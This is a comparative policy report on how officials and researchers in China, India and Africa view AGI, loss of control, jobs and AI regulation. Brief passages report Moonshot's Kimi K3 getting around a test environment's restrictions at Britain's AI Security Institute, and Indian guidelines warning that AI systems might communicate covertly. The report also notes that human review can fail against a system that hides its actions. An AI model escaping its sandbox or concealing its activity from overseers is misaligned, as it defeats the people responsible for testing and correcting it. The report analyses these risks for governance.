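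Even in the week of Amodei's essay, Chinese outlets reported predictions of catastrophe without mockery. On 10 September the state-run *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's translation in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reads like an ordinary summary of foreign news. The same day the Shanghai news site Guancha published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (观察者网, 2026), "OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm", about an essay by Jakub Pachocki. The writer took Pachocki's argument seriously, explained at length why nobody fully understands how large models work, and told readers that people may well be losing their understanding of AI and control over it.

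Amodei published his essay two days later. Along with the chip restrictions, he asked for a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Within days the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China and touched only lightly on the slowdown itself. The contrast with the paper's earlier report suggests that his demands on China caused the offence, although his essay was also harder to ignore because it attracted much more attention than the earlier warnings.

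Sheehan and Zhuang describe scepticism outside government, but not outright rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Both doubts were also common in the United States. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier AI and an interest in slowing down as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang don't think the wider community has embraced the idea.

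The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September in an outlet of the internet regulator. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), notes that he did not mention human extinction. His greatest concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, and his second was cyberthreats that make it easier to steal personal data. He also warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), concludes that the Communist Party worries above all about AI's effect on its control of politics.

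That is a fair reading of Chen's essay, but Chen is in charge of counter-intelligence, so he would probably write about foreign powers and social unrest even if he privately thought that AI might kill everyone. His essay does show that "AI security" can mean something different in Beijing than in San Francisco. The American models that worry him could do so even if they were entirely under control, as long as the people controlling them were hostile to China.

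### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, printed a much starker warning in an essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan describes deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then says it is "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and there might even be risks to human survival.

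Qing Yuan's phrase for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous. Some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026). A column on the Chinese portal Sina, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"; 余, 2026), had used a more literal term, *zhineng baozha*, in August for the moment when automated researchers compress a decade of progress into a year. Perhaps Qing Yuan only meant that AI is advancing very fast, but the sentence is about AI acquiring goals of its own along the way, which is the usual fear about an intelligence explosion.

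The essay can be read as a sign that Party policy is shifting. *Qiushi* exists to explain the Party's thinking, and Sheehan, whom Thibodeau cites, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump, when the editors had good reason to be careful. They stood by the warning afterwards, and on 27 November the journal's website republished it word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". That article is an extract from the same essay, so it is not a second source.

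The journal may instead have been airing its own view. Qing Yuan signs the essay without naming any office. The warning is one sentence in a long text that gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and American export controls. Qing Yuan's quotations from Xi are about openness, safety and cooperation, not extinction.

The remedies also sound familiar. A companion extract, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), "Working together to build a fair and reasonable global AI governance system", calls for AI to stay under human control, for red lines that nobody may cross, and for room for industry to experiment. It does not call for AI development to slow down. It recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan's reason is that rival countries need to build trust before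 they can agree on anything harder.

The second reading is more convincing as an account of policy, because nothing Qing Yuan recommends would require China to change course. The essay may still be important, because it shows that a Party author can now repeat the warning about survival in the journal that officials read for guidance. That warning had already appeared in the expert commentary on the 2025 framework, but few people outside the field would have read it there. If the warning does lead to new policy, the first sign might be a provision in the new AI law that restricts the training of the most capable models. Neither the essay's recommendations nor the agent guidelines would restrict that training.

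### Where the scientists disagree

China's leading AI scientists were discussing loss of control well before regulators were. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the writings and speeches of three of them. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Bo, of Tsinghua University, helped found the field in China in the 1970s.

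Of the three, Huang has the clearest view on timing. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain" that matched or surpassed the human brain, and since then his forecasts for AGI have stayed close to 2045. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster. His date is close to the forecast of AI Impacts' whole sample in 2023, and later than the forecast of its Asian-educated respondents. In 2015 he was hopeful about the result. He expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than humanity, but added that whether people would meet "angels or devils" remained to be seen.

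Zhang is less interested in dates because he thinks the loss of control has already begun. In a 2022 speech he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as intelligent as people, but "we have already lost control" while their intelligence is still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and that their designers can't fully explain or predict their behaviour. He believes this can't be completely fixed, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent at all. He also says that if machines surpass human intelligence, people will lose control of them, so such machines need to be restricted and regulated.

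Zhou is more optimistic about combining the two. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would be a straight line at 45 degrees. The slogan is clear, but the angle depends on the units, and nobody has a unit for safety. Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with some of the largest and best safety research in China. It is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's attempt to build safety into a model from the start, because the model's training doesn't obviously differ from standard methods.

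They also differ on whether to slow down. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed, implausibly, that the letter had delayed GPT-5, and then said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. A pause would not make existing models less capable, but it would delay more capable ones, so his two positions are hard to reconcile. He has also called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development, though he doubted anyone would. His own academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

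Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), as did two other prominent Tsinghua professors, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan. The paper warns of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and asks companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It is a compromise among 25 authors, so it does not show how likely Yao thinks the worst outcome is. But Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation, so the professors' names were attached to the warning in China as well as abroad.

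Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone furthest in warning of the danger. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Two months later he told the United Nations Security Council that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect human beings, and that finding one might take decades. Zhang worries that intelligent machines will not fully obey, whereas Zeng worries that they may have no reason to care about people, which the better engineering that Zhou proposes might not fix. The Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, gave Zeng a platform in January 2026, when it ran a conversation between him and one of its commentators, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence".

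These five are among the most outspoken people in a large field, so their views say little about the average Chinese researcher.

### AGI and superintelligence in the companies

Several Chinese companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing start-up Zhipu, told Thorbecke that this had been the company's mission since its founding in 2019. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua held a summit called AGI-Next, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also appears devoted to AGI, judging by Thompson's description of a leaked transcript from a closed investor meeting in May 2026. The transcript is better evidence than a press release because Liang was not speaking to the public or to officials, but founders have reason to sound ambitious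 in front of investors.

Company leaders also talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that other laboratories discuss it on earnings calls. He thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and describes himself as an outlier in this view.

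Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in artificial superintelligence. Some evidence supports this. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports Zhang Peng's view that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, and that the concept was too vague for a precise forecast. A system that beats people at only some things isn't superintelligence by the usual definition. But Zhang was answering a question about 2030, and he did not say that machines would stop improving after that.

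Alibaba is a clear counterexample. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in Hangzhou under a giant screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Wu presented AGI as a stage on the way to systems that improve themselves and surpass humans. Alibaba's shares then rose to historic levels, so he had a commercial reason to say this. But the other companies had the same incentive to claim a belief in AGI, so discounting his claim as marketing would mean discounting theirs too.

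The claim also conflates doubting that superintelligence will ever exist with expecting it to come slowly. ChinaTalk offers evidence that Chinese scientists expect slow progress. Qian finds that they increasingly see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but tend to imagine it as gradual and dependent on robots that learn from the physical world, whereas many Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. This view is consistent with both the AI Impacts surveys and the reports of Chinese scepticism. It would also be natural for companies with few advanced chips in a country with a strong robotics industry.

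Chinese executives may therefore expect superintelligence later than their American rivals do, and expect the Americans to reach it first. At the January summit Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Chorzempa thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and borrow their solutions.

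This might explain why Chinese executives said so little about runaway AI in September, when their American counterparts were calling for a slowdown. The plan is risky because followers can have control problems before the leaders have solved them. In August 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

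### Public statements and private beliefs

China's authorities strictly control the media, universities and online speech, according to *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026). Scientists there generally avoid contradicting the Party in public and sometimes repeat a message officials have given them. Logogram argues that they still have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled on a position. For most of the past decade, extreme risk from AI was such a subject.

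Chinese censors do not seem to forbid discussion of human extinction. The Sina column on existential risk explained the idea to a general audience and predicted human-level AI by 2030. When Chinese bloggers summarised *AI 2027*, an American scenario in which AI takes over the world, they kept the takeover and cut the politically sensitive parts. If an executive never mentions extinction, fear of censorship is therefore probably not the reason, though he may be thinking of his investors or of officials who want to hear about adoption.

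Some people in Washington suspect the opposite, that Chinese experts only pretend to worry about AI in order to reassure foreigners. Logogram finds this unlikely because most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Logogram concedes that some experts take up AI safety partly to look like farsighted members of an international elite, and suspects this most of those whose interest is recent and shallow. Huang, who was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, is harder to suspect of this. Zhang Bo has a more ordinary conflict of interest, as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

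The timing of a statement also affects how much it reveals about the speaker's own view. Huang and Zhang were probably saying what they thought when they first gave their warnings, because there was no official text on loss of control for them to echo. Since November 2026, a Chinese scientist who warns that AI could threaten human survival may only be agreeing with *Qiushi*.

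## What Indian officials and researchers expect

Indian officials expect AI to make their country richer, and most of what they publish is about how to achieve this. Like Chinese regulators, they name loss of control as a risk, but they treat it mostly as a matter of safeguards in particular industries. Their most precise forecasts are about growth and jobs, including a warning that AI could shrink the industry that made India a technology exporter. In 2026 they began work on an AI law, months after telling Parliament that India did not need one yet.

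### From "AI for All" to the IndiaAI Mission

In his 2018–19 budget speech, India's finance minister asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to set up a national AI programme, according to the OECD's entry on the *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. NITI Aayog published a discussion paper that year, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, under the slogan "AI for All". The paper concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport, and aimed for "social and inclusive growth", in the words of NIUA's summary. In the foreword, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, wrote that the think tank had deliberately left out questions of cost and execution.

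The choice of fields helps explain why Indian officials have written little about when AI will match human beings. A diagnostic program that is clearly worse than a good doctor can still be valuable in a district where most people never see a doctor. Officials thinking about such districts care more whether a system is cheap and works in Tamil than whether it will surpass human intelligence by 2040.

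Abraham, Hickok and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, called NITI Aayog's paper a welcome step. They noted in their response, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, that the paper's answer to possible job losses was retraining. Retraining was still NITI Aayog's main answer seven years later.

The government started spending on a larger scale in March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) puts the mission's budget at more than ₹10,000 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The money goes to computing power, public datasets, training, applications and models that work in Indian languages. By February 2026 the mission offered researchers and start-ups subsidised use of more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Its target is 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's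 *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

### The guidelines of November 2025

The IT ministry released its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the committee that wrote them. The committee adopted seven principles, which it called sutras. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal.

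Taken literally, this principle would seldom decide anything, because all else is seldom equal. But the committee also told regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and to concentrate on "real and present harm" and on threats to life, livelihood or well-being. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on whoever wants to restrict a system. Critics in The Wire, who share the concerns of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complain that this puts speed ahead of precaution. They also object that the government would face no new binding duties when it uses AI in welfare and policing.

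The committee sorted the risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It added that children need special protection, and that women do too because they suffer most from deepfakes. It listed lethal autonomous weapons among the security threats, although India voted against a United Nations resolution on them in 2023.

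Mass unemployment is not one of the six categories, and the committee did not mention human extinction. The omission of unemployment is odd because a month earlier NITI Aayog had warned that India could lose 1.5 million technology jobs, and Debjani Ghosh, who wrote a foreword to that report, also sat on the committee. The members did ask India's AI Safety Institute to study the effects of AI on labour, but they may have seen unemployment as a matter of economic policy, which other ministries handle.

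The committee gives loss of control a short section, where it writes that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict. Elsewhere it warns that advanced systems might invent covert ways to communicate and work together, and so "cause disruptive loss of control". Its main remedy is to have people review AI decisions at critical points and override them where necessary. Where machines act too fast for this, as in algorithmic trading, it suggests circuit breakers that halt them automatically. It also wants operators in critical sectors to monitor and test their systems regularly and keep audit trails.

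These measures suit a system that malfunctions, but they would work less well against one that hides what it is doing, because a human reviewer might see only what the system reveals. They also depend on whoever runs the AI in India. A bank in Mumbai can stop its own trading software, but not a model running in an American data centre.

The committee reported only one forecast of how capable AI will become. It wrote that "some experts speculate" that AI will outperform people in fields such as communication and scientific research within a decade. The forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of 2023. "Some" is accurate, because the respondents as a group gave a later date for machines outperforming people at every task. The committee asked what such progress would mean for policy "if that is a real possibility", but did not say how likely it considered it.

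The committee preferred to learn from experience. It proposed a national database to which companies and individuals could report AI incidents without fear of penalties, and an Indian system for classifying risks based on the reported harms. This directs attention to problems that India really has, which foreign researchers may overlook, but a database of past incidents contains nothing about a disaster that has never happened. The committee also recommended scenario planning, which could cover such disasters, but scheduled it for the long term.

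The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is to do much of the technical work. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of similar institutes. It would have no power to block a model, because regulators such as the central bank would still handle enforcement in their own industries. The committee also wanted to continue existing technical projects on bias, privacy, explaining AI decisions and making models forget data they have learned. None of these is mainly about keeping a very capable system under control, though all would help people whom an ordinary system has treated unfairly.

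### Who gains and who loses

NITI Aayog's growth report projects that India's economy will reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 if it keeps growing at 5.7 per cent a year, or $8.3 trillion if it grows at the government's target of 8 per cent. The think tank worked with the consultancy McKinsey to estimate how much of the $1.7 trillion difference AI could supply. The dollar figures in the table are calculated from the report's percentages.

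| Use of AI | Share of the gap | Value in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption across industries | 30–35% | $510–595 billion |
| Research and development | 20–30% | $340–510 billion |
| Technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion |

Outlook Business reported the first row as $500–600 billion. The three rows add up to between 65 and 85 per cent of the gap, so even by the think tank's own estimates, AI would not be enough to reach the target.

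These are estimates of potential and weaker evidence of what officials expect than they look. The analysts started from the growth the government wanted and then looked for ways to produce it. They also suggested that India could capture 10 to 15 per cent of the value AI creates worldwide, although it produces only about 4 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates. India's many engineers might justify some optimism, but several other countries also hope to capture more than their share.

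The think tank NITI Aayog's forecast for jobs is less reassuring. Its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), written with the consultancy BCG and the industry association NASSCOM, sets out two possible futures for technology workers.

| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, with strategic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology services | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
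| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

In her foreword, Ghosh summed up the choice as losing 1.5 million jobs or creating up to 4 million. The table implies a larger loss, of 1.7 to 2.7 million jobs across the two industries, and a smaller gain, of at most 3.6 million. The 4 million may be the difference between the two outcomes for technology services, 6 million and 10 million jobs, but that difference includes jobs that already exist.

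The think tank also did not say how likely either future is. It wrote that the result depends on what government, companies and universities do, so its forecast will be right whether the jobs disappear or multiply. The roadmap is mainly an argument for retraining workers, which the think tank wants done through a national "AI Talent Mission".

The better outcome requires a large rise in demand. BCG studied pilot projects with more than 35 clients and estimated that AI improves productivity in software development by 10 to 20 per cent overall, and by as much as 50 to 60 per cent for simple applications. If each worker produces 20 per cent more, the industry would have to do 50 to 60 per cent more work in 2031 than in 2023 to employ 10 million people, or about 5 to 6 per cent more every year. If each worker produces 50 per cent more, the amount of work would have to roughly double. BCG's figures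 date from 2025 or earlier, and coding tools have improved a great deal since, so the 50 per cent assumption may now be closer to the truth.

The workers expected to benefit from AI are therefore also the ones expected to be harmed by it. For example, a software tester in Hyderabad may have one of the jobs that the think tank expects AI to automate. She may move to better-paid work if her employer uses AI to win new clients, but she may be out of work if it uses AI to serve its existing clients with half the testers. India's output could rise in either case, so the growth report could be right even if the hopeful scenario in the jobs report is wrong.

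The jobs report's panel of outside experts came from IBM, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree, BCG and the call-centre company Teleperformance. They know the industry well and, to their credit, put their names to a possible loss of 1.5 million jobs. But they all manage companies that profit when fewer people can do the same work, and nobody on the panel represented the workers.

### Where Indian experts disagree

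The most influential group wants to spread AI through what Indians call digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, and UPI, which lets people send money between banks by phone. The group's members include Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the volunteer technology group iSPIRT, and the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who explained the idea with Keyzom Ngodup Massally and Rudra Chaudhuri in *What is the DPI Approach* (2023). Sharma and Matthan both sat on the guidelines committee.

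They also hope that technology can enforce some of the rules on AI. In one existing system, a digital token records a person's consent, and organisations can share that person's data only if the token permits it. A company that wanted to train a model on medical records would then need the tokens to obtain them. The committee liked this idea but admitted that tokens control what goes into a model and have little effect on what people do with it afterwards.

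Other researchers doubt that wider access will make AI fair. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan, Erin Arnesen and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 scholars and activists about how AI might discriminate in India. They concluded that fairness tests designed in the West can't simply be used there. American researchers usually test for bias by race and gender, but an Indian lender's model might discriminate by caste, which it could infer from a surname or neighbourhood. Testers would also struggle to detect this bias in data that leave out people without internet access. The guidelines mention caste in an annex, where the committee lists a law protecting Scheduled Castes and Tribes among those that might apply to biased hiring software.

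Language is a related worry. Kalika Bali, another member of the guidelines committee, co-wrote *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts the world's languages into six classes by how much data researchers have for them, and no Indian language is in the top class. On labour, the Fairwork India project at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore has rated delivery and taxi apps on how they treat their workers, whose pay and tasks already depend on algorithms. NITI Aayog expects India to have about 23.5 million gig and platform workers by 2029–30, nearly three times the number its technology services industry employed in 2023.

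A third camp thinks India can't rely on other people's models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, wrote in his foreword to the guidelines that a few global players control most of the world's computing power, data and models. According to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government said in August 2026 that it was backing 20 Indian foundation models, which are general models that others build on. Twelve are to handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are small language models.

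India's resources are modest for building frontier AI. ANI also reported that the mission had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects. The national pool of 38,000 chips could supply that in about ten days, and Meta used roughly 31 million GPU-hours in 2024 to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models. The Indian figure may leave out separate allocations for the developers of the 20 foundation models. Anirudh Suri argues in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (2025) that India lacks talent, data and research as well as chips. A model that works well in Marathi and runs on Indian servers is a more realistic goal than a frontier model, and it would meet much of the demand for independence.

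Catastrophic risk attracts less attention than any of these subjects, though some prominent people take an interest in it. Ravindran, the committee's chairman, represented India on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. Mithun MK called on India to support a temporary pause. Then, in September 2026, *The door is open* (Hindustan Times, 2026) urged the government to legislate to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

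Amlan Mohanty, who also sat on the committee, may have been the most effective advocate of putting loss of control on India's official list, though he is better known for opposing heavy regulation. *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, which he published in April 2025 through CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, proposed classifying AI uses by their potential for malicious use, discrimination, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security. Seven months later the committee listed all five and added lack of transparency. Indian experts can thus accept that AI might escape control and still want companies to begin with voluntary rules.

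### The missing survey

No published survey with a sound sample shows what Indian AI researchers or policymakers expect. The AI Impacts and London surveys either had too few Indian respondents or did not report their answers separately. Sambasivan and colleagues' 36 interviews were about fairness, and the interviewees were not a random sample.

The consultation on the guidelines was larger, with more than 2,500 submissions, but it is poor evidence of when participants think AI will surpass human beings. Ministries, companies and campaigners chose to take part because they wanted to influence the result, so their submissions show what they wanted the government to do, which may have little to do with what they expect.

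Strategy documents have a different weakness: they hide disagreement. *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, by Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), describes several conflicting views inside the government. The IT ministry favoured light regulation, but in March 2024 the government suddenly ordered companies to get permission before releasing certain models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism. Readers of the official strategies alone would not have expected either step.

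The documents are also not fully independent of one another. Ghosh and Matthan both helped write the guidelines. Ghosh also wrote forewords to both NITI Aayog reports, and Matthan advised on the growth report. All three documents give an optimistic view of adoption partly because some of the same people worked on them. An anonymous survey could show whether the engineers at Infosys, or the civil servants who will have to run the retraining schemes, are equally optimistic. It could also collect estimates of dates and probabilities, which official documents almost never contain.

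### Towards a law in 2026

In November 2025 the guidelines committee wrote that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", and in December the government told the upper house of Parliament the same thing. That month the government also insisted that its approach did "not allow unrestricted deployment" of high-risk AI, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). It gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the dangers. It did not mention loss of control, but that danger reappeared in its summary of the guidelines two months later, just before the New Delhi summit.

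By the summer, officials had begun to change their minds. In July, Krishnan said existing rules had been adequate so far but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Later that month he said that the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, now restricted access to some frontier models, and that India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He said this two months before Amodei's essay, so the calls for a slowdown in September can't have started the change.

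On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes him as calling deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". The paper would also cover security and skills, and industry would have a key role in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). These plans suggest a law against harms that Indians have already experienced. Business Today's *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety* describes fraudsters using deepfakes against Indian citizens. Since February, platforms have had to remove illegal deepfakes within three hours of an official or court order.

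Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain what had changed. He also called on the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating AI. He was presumably including India, since the government often cites a Stanford index that ranks it third.

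The consultation paper did not appear in November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation, amid worldwide concern about what AI might do to encryption. In September, ministry sources had treated frontier models as a matter for other countries, but by December developments in those models were delaying India's own AI law.

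## What African policymakers and researchers expect

Like India's government, African governments expect AI to speed up development, but they are less confident that their own countries will share in the gains. They usually fear that Africans will buy AI from abroad, supply it with data and have little say in how it works. A small group of researchers, several of them based in Nairobi or Cape Town, argues that an AI disaster could hurt African countries more than rich ones. Hardly anyone has asked African AI researchers when they think machines will match people, or how dangerous that would be.

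### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU), to which every state on the continent belongs, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy names agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors for AI. AU officials hope AI will predict droughts and crop diseases, help diagnose malaria and tuberculosis, and let people who cannot read use public services.

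The drafters admit that they had little African evidence on what AI is worth. They took the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add $2.2 to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculated that Africa would gain $110 to $220 billion a year if it captured 5 per cent. Africa produces only about 3 per cent of the world's output, so this assumes that its share of the gains will exceed its share of the economy. They also quote an estimate by PwC, another consultancy, that AI could contribute up to $1.5 trillion, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". Elsewhere they put that GDP at about $3.4 trillion, so $1.5 trillion would be 44 per cent of it, and 6 per cent would be about $200 billion.

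Their list of the main risks is mostly about fairness and independence. It includes biased systems, lost jobs, a wider gap between men and women, and an "AI divide" between Africa and the rest of the world. They also worry that data centres will use up water in dry regions, that foreign technology will undermine national sovereignty, and that AI companies will appropriate indigenous knowledge.

The list doesn't include AI that escapes human control. In its section on safety, the document defines a safe and secure system mainly as one that intruders can't get into, though it also warns that military AI could set off escalating threats by wrongly predicting a conflict. It asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but doesn't explain what those risks are. It also calls for an ethics board to review applications from groups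 that plan to build large AI systems with significant effects on African societies, though it isn't clear why developers outside Africa would apply.

The AU wants African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, so that Africa controls its own AI. It also proposes a regional fund that would draw on foreign donors, but gives no amount. An OECD (2026) entry updated in May still gives the implementation period as 2025 to 2030. The AU set aside the first two years for rules, national strategies and fundraising, planned a review for 2027, and scheduled the core projects to start in 2028. Dario Amodei said in September that AI agents could take over the internet within a year, which would be before the core projects begin.

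### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion

In April 2025, ministers and officials at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Rwanda signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, about fifty times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The fund is to use public, private and philanthropic money to pay for computing infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. The signatories also promised to favour African suppliers when buying AI, and endorsed a scientific panel to study AI's risks and benefits. They called for safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy, but did not name a particular disaster to prevent.

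The declaration's published text lists 52 states as signatories, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* counts 49 states. The declaration has wide formal support by either count. The published list does not include Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt.

The signatories did not say who would contribute how much to the Kigali fund, or by when, and later announcements suggest that most of the money has yet to arrive. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme launched a separate AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi. Eight months later they were still trying to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that AI was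 the main subject when African leaders met in Nairobi in May. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort. He would have had less reason to propose it if the Kigali fund were already investing on the scale its founders promised.

On 1 December, Smart Africa helped launch the AI Leaders Collective. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), the group aims to turn Africa's AI priorities into results.

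### How national strategies differ

In 2024 the AU counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compares strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries, though most African states still had neither by mid-2026. The paper rates each document's tone and its attention to safety, defined broadly to include ethics and governance. It also rates 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the AU. The table gives the ratings for seven countries. "Instrumental" means that the drafters treat AI as a development tool that needs managing.

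| Country | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not rated |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium to high | Low |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium to high | Medium |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium to high |

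All thirteen strategies put a strong emphasis on development, so they differ mainly in what else they cover. Egypt's first strategy, from 2021, concentrated on AI in government, skills, start-ups and language processing. Nigeria's strategy links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy but also includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism", lost jobs and the power of technology platforms as problems for the government to manage. Kenya was still working on a separate AI policy in July 2026, according to Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing it (*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, 2026).

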